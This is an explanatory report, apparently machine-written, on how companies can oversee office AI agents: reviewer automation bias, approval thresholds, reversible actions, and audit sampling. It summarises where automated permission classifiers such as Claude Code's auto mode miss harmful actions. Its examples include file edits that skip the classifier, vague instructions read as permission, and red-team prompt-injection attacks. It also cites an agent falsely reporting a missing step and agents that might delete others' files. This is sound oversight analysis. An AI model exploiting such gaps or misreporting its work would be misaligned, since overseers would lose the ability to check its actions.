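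*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the kind of error affects whether people catch it. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about which emissions to count, although the rules were on the screen. The workers weren't professionals, but the pattern probably applies to offices too. Ines would spot a misspelled name more easily than a refund that breaks a clause in the client's contract.

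Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's first three answers, making them all correct for some workers and all incorrect for others. This made no clear difference to how workers handled the remaining seven. But workers who already disliked AI and automation caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct answers. Someone who trusts AI may therefore be prone to automation bias before seeing any of an agent's work.

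### Whether calling an agent an employee makes people check less

Ferrazzi and Smith report that people caught 18% fewer errors in work by an "AI employee". This figure comes from an experiment by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues at Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), described in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), and applies only to a minority of the participants. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

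The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the supposed author varied at random. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. The table shows how the share of errors caught changed with the supposed author.

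| | All managers | Firm does not list AI agents on its charts | Firm lists AI agents on its charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, AI tool | 41% | 42% | 37% |
| Change with AI employee | −0.4 points | +1.5 points | −7.1 points |
| Change with human employee | −0.1 points | −1.7 points | +5.3 points |

Managers as a whole caught about 41% of the errors, with no detectable difference between those who thought the work came from a tool, an AI employee or a person. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that managers in general check AI's work less carefully than a colleague's.

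Managers whose firms already list AI agents on organizational or workflow charts, 23% of those surveyed, were the exception. When they believed an AI employee had written the documents, the share of errors they caught fell from 37% to about 30%, a drop of nearly a fifth. The paper's main measure, which also reflects false alarms, fell by 16%. These managers also took 9 points less responsibility for the documents, out of 100, and assigned 8 points more to the AI.

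They also asked for a second reviewer more often. When asking was free, 98% of managers in the comparison group did so. Among managers who could lose part of their payment by asking, half asked if they thought a tool had drafted the documents, and about 72% asked if they thought an AI employee had. Matthew Kropp of BCG called this passing the buck in an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). But managers who have missed more than half of the errors should ask for help. By the study's own measure, the AI employee label made the managers who risked losing payment better at deciding when to ask.

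Accounts of the experiment differ on how widely the drop applies. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the 18% figure without mentioning the subgroup, and Rogelberg also describes the effect as general. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly notes that the overall differences were not significant. The subgroup had only about 60 managers for each supposed author, so chance could have produced much of the difference. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not explain the difference. Still, the experiment should be repeated before companies plan around the 18% figure.

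The 18% drop in the first section's example would apply to Ines only if she worked at a firm that treats its agents as staff, and it might not apply even then.

### What changes when the agent is your own

Pairing could make automation bias weaker or stronger. None of these experiments compared a paired employee with another reviewer, so the evidence is indirect.

Ines's name is on her agent's messages, which should encourage her to read them. In an interview for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles argues that people who draft an email with ChatGPT will probably read it before sending it because they are clearly responsible for it. By this reasoning, a shadow agent should get more careful review than a digital employee with its own account. But the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were also checking replies that would go out as their own,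 and most of them missed any given error. They might have read more carefully if the patients had been real, so this is only weak evidence that having their name on a message isn't enough to make people check it carefully.

An agent that has learned from Ines's old emails also writes like her. She might stop to think about a stranger's odd phrase, but probably not about her own phrasing. Beck and colleagues mention that familiarity can override careful reasoning, but they didn't test it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of even the broader concern that fluent language makes automation bias more likely. The effect of an agent that imitates its reviewer is therefore unknown.

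Ines also gains from the agent's speed, so she has a reason to check less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. The cost of checking can be large. In the web-browsing study, people spent about four minutes on each answer and caught 54% of the wrong ones. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, checking at that rate takes

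4 minutes ÷ (0.02 × 0.54) ≈ 370 minutes

or just over six hours for each error caught. If a typical error costs Ines an hour of apologies but costs the firm two days of work, checking every action makes sense for the firm but not for her.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* develops this idea in a mathematical model. In the model, even unbiased workers may rationally delegate too much and check too little if they consider only their own interests, and slight differences in how well people can verify work can lead to very different behavior. The paper's result comes from a model rather than a test on real workers, but it suggests that some apparent automation bias may be a sensible response to incentives, which warnings about bias would not change.

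Pairing's main advantage is that the employee knows the work, and there is some evidence that this helps. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But those results concern knowledge of a field. Ines also knows that one client hates phone calls and that another changed banks in March, and no experiment here measured how much that helps. It probably helps most with omissions, since she can remember what the agent left out.

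Her knowledge has limits too. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely too much on AI in work slightly outside their own area, such as a developer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. An agent that lets Ines take on contract questions could lead her into the same problem. (She may also lose skill over months of delegating, which a later section covers.)

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

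If reviewers accept mistakes because they start from the machine's answer, forming their own answer first might help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this order with 70 American doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. One group had the AI from the start, while the other made its own diagnosis before seeing the AI's view and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed.

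Doctors who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% on average afterward. Those who started with the AI averaged 85%, but the three-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so accepting its advice was usually right. The researchers planted no errors in that advice, so the trial can't show whether judging first protects people when the AI is wrong.

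The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before seeing CORA's answer, yet they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Answering first therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will keep a correct answer, but it does leave a record of the disagreement. Without that record, nobody would know that Ines had the right answer at first. A firm could also use it to send the case to someone else.

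The agent should not see Ines's answer before it produces its own, because an agent that repeats her mistake would only make her more confident in it. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyze each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that it followed the doctors' views anyway.

Judging first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When doctors who hadn't followed the instructions were left out, it took 92 seconds longer. If the extra time is the same for each of Ines's 15 daily reviews, it adds 14 to 23 minutes to her half hour. But the doctors' cases took more than ten minutes each, and if the extra time instead grows with the length of the review, it adds only three or four minutes.

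For a routine reply, Ines might just note what it has to cover before she opens the draft. This should help her notice a missing address, which she might overlook when comparing the draft with the records. Nobody in these trials tested such a short version.

### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

An agent could instead mark the actions it is unsure about. The doctors' trials did not test a displayed confidence score, but its benefit would depend on how many harmful actions the agent leaves unmarked and how carefully people read the unmarked ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the agent marks 100 as doubtful, including 12 of the harmful ones. Ines could spend four minutes on each marked action and finish in under seven hours, compared with 67 hours for all 1,000. The other 900 would still contain 8 harmful actions, and she would probably read these less carefully because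 the agent seemed sure of them. CORA's citations had a similar effect. They usually pointed to correct answers, but physicians became much less likely to resist wrong answers that appeared to have support.

Explanations from the AI have a poor record of helping reviewers catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, although the explanations contained errors. In the web-browsing study, people similarly accepted wrong answers when the agent's steps looked reasonable. A reviewer who reads a plausible explanation may feel that she has checked the answer when she has only checked the argument for it. Reading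 explanations also takes time, and these summaries don't report how much.

A company could require reasons from the reviewer instead, but the effect depends on which decisions need them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures as a result, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). For a company mainly worried about harmful actions, the additional missed errors matter more than the reduction in false alarms.

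Approval requests often have the same imbalance, because approving takes one click while rejecting means explaining what to do instead. Asking for a short reason for either choice would remove the difference, though Beck and colleagues did not test that. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 15 decisions a day would take five minutes. People might also start pasting the same sentence every time. A question about a specific fact, such as the date on the client's contract, would be harder to answer without checking.

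### Warnings, training and pay

Warnings are easy to give, but these trials provide little reason to rely on them. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the AI could be wrong, so their trial couldn't measure the reminder's effect. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training, as much time as Ines spends reviewing in 40 working days, and many still followed bad advice. Training may be worthwhile for other reasons, but a company shouldn't assume that trained reviewers will catch planted errors until it has tested them.

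Paying for accuracy barely changed performance either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonus was small, and most workers could expect not to win it. But they may also have been trying hard already, and a bonus couldn't teach them the rule behind the errors they missed.

Each of these remedies takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. If Ines can write a reply in three minutes but needs four to check the agent's draft, she would do better to write it herself,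 or to let the agent send it unchecked if a mistake would do little harm.

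## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

A company has to decide whether to allow each kind of action its agents can take, block it, or escalate it to a person for approval. It can also make an action reversible, so that a mistake does little harm and nobody needs to approve it in advance.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Rules that block dangerous actions apply first, rules that allow safe ones apply next, and a person decides the rest. This is cautious because a person reviews any action the company forgot to write a rule for, but it can also fill the approval queue with actions that are unfamiliar but not necessarily dangerous.

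*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask for approval whenever its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Since nobody can unsend an email, an agent that sends 40 a day would create 40 requests, or 80 minutes of review at two minutes each. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should stop and ask, has a narrower rule. An action that takes effect needs approval only if it is also risky, for example because it is destructive, costly or hard to undo outside the agent's workspace. Actions that reach outside the company also count as risky, so an email to a client would still need approval.

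Neither rule accounts for how long the check takes or how likely the reviewer is to catch a mistake, although both factors affect whether asking for approval is worthwhile.

### What a review is worth

A company can compare reviews by the loss each one prevents:

loss prevented per minute = chance of harm × loss if harmful × catch rate ÷ minutes to check

The table applies this to four things Ines's agent might do. All the figures are invented, and the catch rate is 80% throughout.

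| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Minutes to check | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an internal meeting | 3% | $20 | 1 | $0.48 |
| Answer a client's question | 2% | $500 | 2 | $4 |
| Change a client's bank details | 0.5% | $50,000 | 5 | $40 |
| Interpret a clause in a contract | 5% | $400 | 30 | $0.53 |

If a minute of Ines's time costs the firm $1, she should check the replies and the bank details but not the meetings. The bank details are the most valuable to check, even though they are the least likely to be wrong.

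The agent's answer about the contract clause is the most likely to be wrong, but checking it costs $30 and prevents only $16 of loss on average. Leaving it unchecked loses $20 on average, so the firm should allow that only if the answer is worth more than $20. Otherwise it should block the agent from interpreting contracts. The firm could also shorten the check by having the agent link each statement to the relevant line of the contract. If the check then took ten minutes, it would prevent $1.60 of loss per minute and be worth doing.

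### Making an action reversible

A company can also reduce the loss from a mistake. An agent can move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, or hold an email in an outbox for an hour before sending it. These changes help only if somebody notices the mistake in time, for example by checking the outbox within the hour.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that makes a coding agent's commands reversible. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, then runs the command with the network switched off. It sends a separate AI model a report of the effects, including which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the copy and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try something safer.

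Running the command first helps because its text may not reveal what it does. In one example, the same cleanup command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 programming tasks that could easily cause harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of them when no action needed approval, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result might differ with Anthropic's own model.

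Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. Another system in the test let commands run and relied on the agent to undo any damage, and the agent did harm in 21.2% of tasks, about as often as when no approval was required. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex runs commands without approval inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) and asks only when a command would reach outside it.

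A rule like that suits programmers, who do much of their work inside one project. Ines's agent mostly sends things to other people. Her firm could make the agent's calendar changes and record updates reversible, but not its replies to clients.

### When to escalate

Suppose that missing a harmful action costs 50 times as much as having someone review an action. If the reviewer catches everything, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 50, or 2%. If the reviewer misses some, the threshold is higher:

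threshold = cost of a review ÷ (cost of a miss × catch rate)

The threshold is 2.5% when reviewers' catch rate is 80%, and it rises to 14.7% when the catch rate is 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers stopped dangerous commands. A company whose reviewers catch very little should therefore escalate fewer actions.

The company shouldn't automatically allow the others, though. Suppose a review costs 1, and an action has a 10% chance of causing harm that costs 50. Allowing the action costs 5 on average. Escalating it to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions costs 5.3, because the company pays for the review and still suffers most of the harm. The company should block the action unless it is worth more than 5.

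The 50-to-1 ratio comes from Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Turan applied it to actions that should never run, and set a penalty of 5 for letting through an action that only needed approval. Turan chose these values, and a company would have to choose its own.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The threshold formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but each extra request may make the reviewer less careful with the rest. Turan simulated this effect with 125 coding-agent actions. Most were hard cases, which included ambiguous actions such as installing a software package, disguised attacks, and harmless commands that looked alarming. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe and counted the other 83 as dangerous, with 52 needing approval and 31 to be blocked. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases from 0 to 100, and an AI model scored the others. Every action at or above a chosen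 score went to the simulated reviewer.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%, which happens at the 65th request if the capacity is 25. The table shows the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
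|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if every action was sent for review, and 42% got through if only 64% of all actions (80) were sent. Doubling the capacity helped more, cutting the share of dangerous actions that got through from 42% to 22%.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but can't show that real reviewers would do worse with more requests. The curve also overstates how much reviewers catch at the start, because real people miss things even when fresh.

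The labels are uncertain too, since they are one person's judgments. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had three AI personas label the same actions. They agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. If employees differ as much and a company lets each of them set a threshold, protection will vary widely from one employee to another.

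A company shouldn't copy the 64% rate, because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with perhaps one in thousands in an office. That rate was also more than three times the reviewer's capacity. It was still the best rate because the AI model had given many dangerous actions low scores, and showing those to a tired reviewer was better than letting them all through.

In this simulation, too many requests do harm because dangerous actions wait behind harmless ones. If the reviewer took the riskiest requests first, adding low-risk ones would do no harm because they would come last. A company can't sort requests that haven't arrived yet, but it can sort a batch that built up overnight, so Ines could read the change of bank details before the meeting invitations.

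### Thirty harmful actions a day

The agents at the company with 1,000 employees take 300,000 actions a day. Suppose 30 of those are harmful and the company escalates 5% of all actions, including 27 of the 30. Even perfect reviewers would miss the other 3, because they never see them. If employees catch 80% of the harmful actions they review, they stop about 22, and about 8 of the 30 get through. If they catch 13.6%, they stop about 4, and about 26 get through.

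The company could escalate more actions or fewer. The last two rows of this table use invented catch rates to show what could happen if employees checked each request less carefully the more requests they received.

| Share escalated | Hours of review per day | Harmful actions escalated | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 27 of 30 | 13.6% | 26 |
| 5% | 500 | 27 of 30 | 80% | 8 |
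| 10% | 1,000 | 29 of 30 | 70% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 24 of 30 | 90% | 8 |

Doubling the number of approval requests finds two more harmful actions but lets more harmful ones through overall. Escalating 1% of actions gives the same result as escalating 5%, with a fifth of the work.

A catch rate of 80% is optimistic here. At an escalation rate of 5%, only about one request in 556 is harmful, so an employee with 15 requests a day would see a harmful one about every seven weeks. People miss a much larger share of targets when they are that rare. The company would do better to find a way to ask less often while still asking about most of the harmful actions.

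### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can present a plan for the whole task and ask for approval once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions.

Ines could end each day by approving a plan for what her agent will do overnight. Under the plan, the agent might answer clients' questions about settlement without promising any dates, and leave everything else for the morning. If approving the plan took her five minutes and replaced ten of her 15 approval requests, she would save 15 minutes a day.

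Plan approval works best for catching mistakes in what the agent intends to do. A person reviewing a plan can't see the mistakes the agent will make while carrying it out, so those need a different check. For example, Ines may approve "correct the country codes on the pending payments" without knowing that the agent will put York in the wrong country.

A vague plan can permit almost anything. "Resolve the Hong Kong complaint" could cover a reply, a refund or a change to the client's account. If the plan names the client, the permitted actions and a spending limit, Ines can tell what she is approving or rejecting, and software can check the agent's actions against the plan. No trial seems to have tested whether people who approve plans let through fewer harmful actions than people who approve steps.

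### How auto mode decides

The most widely used automated check is probably Claude Code's auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams, which would extend its use well beyond programming.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do most actions the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can undo them using the project's version history. Everything else, including commands, web requests and the use of outside services, goes to the classifier.

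The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, the same model reasons through the action before making a final decision. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, switching off security logs and changing shared systems without review. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. Human reviewers usually see the explanations, which can lead them to accept mistakes.

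Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, it avoids about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. Using only the quick decision would make sense if that miss would do more harm than those false alarms, which may be true for payments but not for moving files. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

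With these error rates, auto mode would stop 25 of the company's 30 harmful actions and let 5 through. It would also block about 1,200 harmless actions a day, or just over one per employee. This is better than any result in the earlier table. However, the error rates for office work may well differ from those for programming.

The company would lose much of the benefit if it let employees decide on every blocked action. Employees with a catch rate of 13.6% would approve about 22 of the 25 harmful ones. They would probably do better than that, because about one request in 50 would be harmful instead of one in 556. Even so, blocking an action that could do great damage is safer than escalating it to a careless reviewer. Auto mode never allows some actions, such as sending company secrets outside, even when the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the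 command personally.

In the flagged real sessions Anthropic examined, serious unintended harm was also rarer with auto mode than with manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%), and auto mode did better at every level of severity. But people doing riskier work may have chosen to approve each step themselves.

Some customers still have a person approve certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, draws on interviews with staff at three of them. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman approves each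 step by hand when the agent works on live systems.

These are satisfied customers in a company's own publicity, but their exceptions are informative. Messages to other people are a small part of what an agent does for a programmer but most of what it does for Ines, so a firm that copied Magnussen's rule would leave her with far more approval requests than a programmer has.

### The case against relying on automated checks

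Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far (plausible range 74% to 87%). More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Agents often edited a file directly when the command they would normally use was unavailable. Even among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

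Anthropic found a similar weakness in most of the misses it examined. The classifier had recognized the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. A user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not approved overwriting the project's history. Office instructions are often at least as vague, and a paired employee may give dozens of them a day.

A shared check can also fail for everyone at once. If a thousand agents use the same classifier and it wrongly treats refunds as routine, none of them will ask for approval before issuing one, whereas a thousand reviewers would make different mistakes.

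Most of the favorable evidence also comes from Anthropic, and some of it is weaker than it looks. In a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long criticized the security of coding agents, would like to believe the problem is solved but asked for more independent confirmation (Willison (2026)).

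These objections are good reasons to limit what an automated check can allow, but they don't show that people would do better. Ji and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same actions. They chose ambiguous tasks and present their result as a test of a different workload, not a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%. When Anthropic gave people and the classifier the same dangerous commands, the classifier caught far more of them. Anthropic still does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. But employees' reviews may not be careful, so a company should compare the classifier with the review its employees actually do.

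Companies can also fix an automated check once for everyone who uses it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen.

Giving approvers better evidence may help even more than stricter rules. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version. Judging from the conversation alone, their AI approver blocked 62% of the harmless versions. When it also received a report of what the command had done, it blocked 1%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. People might also find an approval box easier to judge if it listed the records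 an action would change instead of showing only the command, though Wu and colleagues tested only AI approvers.

### Giving risky cases more attention

A company can also check some actions more closely than others. The best evidence for this comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual procedure or to one with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

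| | Two radiologists for everyone | AI decides between one and two |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which radiologists using an AI procedure found more cancers with no more false alarms, while their reading workload fell by 44.2%. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial gives good evidence that the AI procedure was not much worse on that measure. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

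A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software decided only which ones got a second reading, so the trial doesn't show that a company can safely let low-risk actions go unchecked. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the higher detection rate can't be attributed to its risk scores alone. For shadow agents, the closest equivalent would be for Ines to check every payment and a colleague to check the riskiest ones as well. That would save time at a firm where two people already approve every payment, but it would add work at a firm where only one does.

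Risk can also change during a task. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined two collections of agents' records and found that statistical models predicted errors better when they took earlier errors into account. In one session, a coding agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The evidence is preliminary, because one test contained only 52 errors and the researchers are still unsure of some labels.

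They then simulated a supervisor who could take control of a project or hand it back to an AI. The supervisor was in control 46% of the time in the standard simulation, 1% when errors were half as likely to trigger further errors, and 74% when they were one and a half times as likely to. Raising the fixed cost of human control from three quarters of its standard level to one and a quarter cut the supervisor's time in control from 76% to 14%. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that checking makes errors less likely to spread. But the basic idea would be easy for a company to apply. If Ines rejects a draft because the agent misread a record, software could also send her the agent's next ten actions, then return to the normal threshold.

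### Work that software can verify

People need to review very little when software can prove that the result is right. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to work on next. A program called Lean checked every step, so nobody had to read the proof's 13 million lines, which would take a person about 3,600 hours at one line a second.

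Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the right theorem. Anthropic explains that people therefore wrote the one-line statement of the goal themselves, and another program confirmed that it matched the standard version. The human check was short, but a mistake in that line could have made the rest of the work worthless.

Checking the result also doesn't show what the agents did along the way. Agents could produce a perfect proof after deleting somebody else's files to make room for it. When Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents, it added several layers of safety controls, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026).

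Most work has no equivalent of Lean, but some has a useful partial check. At Nuro, agents work overnight to improve scores on tests of the company's self-driving software. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left Zhou three pull requests to review. A score is weaker evidence than a proof, because a change can raise the score without making the car drive better.

In an office, software can confirm that an invoice matches its order or that a country code matches an address. It could check every date, amount and account number in the replies of Ines's agent against the firm's records, so that she could read for problems those checks miss. For example, a draft might ignore a new address the client mentioned, even though every fact in it is correct.

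## Auditing a sample of the remaining actions

If the company with 1,000 employees escalates 5% of its agents' actions, the other 285,000 a day go ahead without anyone seeing them. The company can still estimate how many of these are wrong by having people check an audit sample, a random selection of completed actions. A company of almost any size can find out whether errors are common by checking a sample of about 3,000. But sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, and it finds errors only after the actions are done.

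### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the actions is bad, meaning harmful or wrong. One random draw misses the bad actions with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n draws all miss them is

(1 − p)^n

If one action in 1,000 is bad, a company has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). At two minutes per action, this takes 100 hours.

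The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate, p, when reviewers find nothing wrong. If p were above 1 in 1,000, reviewers who checked 3,000 actions would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. More generally, the 95% upper limit on p after n clean draws is about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% after 300 draws, 0.1% after 3,000 and 0.01% after 30,000. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes ten times as many hours of review.

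When reviewers do find errors, the estimate is still rough. Six bad actions in a sample of 3,000 suggest a rate of 0.2%, with a plausible range of 0.07% to 0.44%. The company would then have between 210 and 1,240 bad actions a day.

### Why a bigger company doesn't need a bigger sample

The number of agents is not in the formula and matters only when the sample is a large share of the agents' actions. The table shows how many draws give a 95% chance of finding a bad action if one in 1,000 is bad and each agent takes 300 actions a day.

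| Employees | Actions per day | Draws | Hours of auditing | Hours of approvals at a 5% escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 63 | 5 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 2,850 | 95 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 2,980 | 99 | 500 |
| 90,000 | 27 million | 3,000 | 100 | 45,000 |

The audit takes about four seconds of work per employee in the largest company and more than six hours per employee in the smallest. A firm of ten would therefore have to spread it over a month.

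Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, works this way when it checks its contractors' claims records. For one contractor, it had 25,393 possible omissions and drew a random subsample of 315. For another, it had 1,261,828, about fifty times as many, and again drew 315. A sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about 5.5 points at worst. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, the size of a large population likewise has a negligible effect on the sample size an auditor needs.

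However, this works only for a single error rate covering the whole company. If the company wants a separate rate for each of 50 departments, it needs about 3,000 draws from each, or 5,000 hours of review in total. It can't do this for individual agents. Ines's agent takes 300 actions a day, and a company-wide sample of 3,000 would include about three of them. If her instructions cause her agent to keep making a mistake that no other agent makes, the audit will probably miss it.

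### Harm that comes to light late, or never

If the company spreads its 3,000 checks over 20 working days, it checks 150 actions a day, which takes five hours and covers one in every 1,900 unapproved actions. If a new fault appears, the agents will take 1,900 bad actions on average before one turns up in the sample. They will take about 5,700 before the chance of having found one reaches 95%.

Those numbers don't depend on how often the fault occurs. A fault that spoils 1% of actions produces 5,700 bad ones in two days, and one that spoils 0.1% takes 20 days to produce as many. But the numbers do grow with the number of agents. With 90,000 agents and the same 150 checks a day, an average of about 171,000 bad actions occur before the first is discovered. The same number of checks can still measure the error rate in a larger company, but keeping the damage constant requires the number of checks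 to grow with the number of agents.

Rare disasters are even harder to detect by sampling. In the previous section's example, 3 of the day's 30 harmful actions were among the 285,000 that nobody reviewed. If reviewers checked a sample of 3,000 and found no harmful actions, they could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 285 in total, a limit almost a hundred times the true number. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three that day, they would have to check 180,000 actions, which would take 6,000 hours. Over a year of sampling, five full-time reviewers could expect to find about three such actions. If one of them had emptied a client's account, the client would have reported it long before a reviewer found it. A company has to control that kind of action by blocking it or requiring approval.

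### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If a company knows their catch rate and how often they flag harmless actions (the false alarm rate), it can correct the result:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

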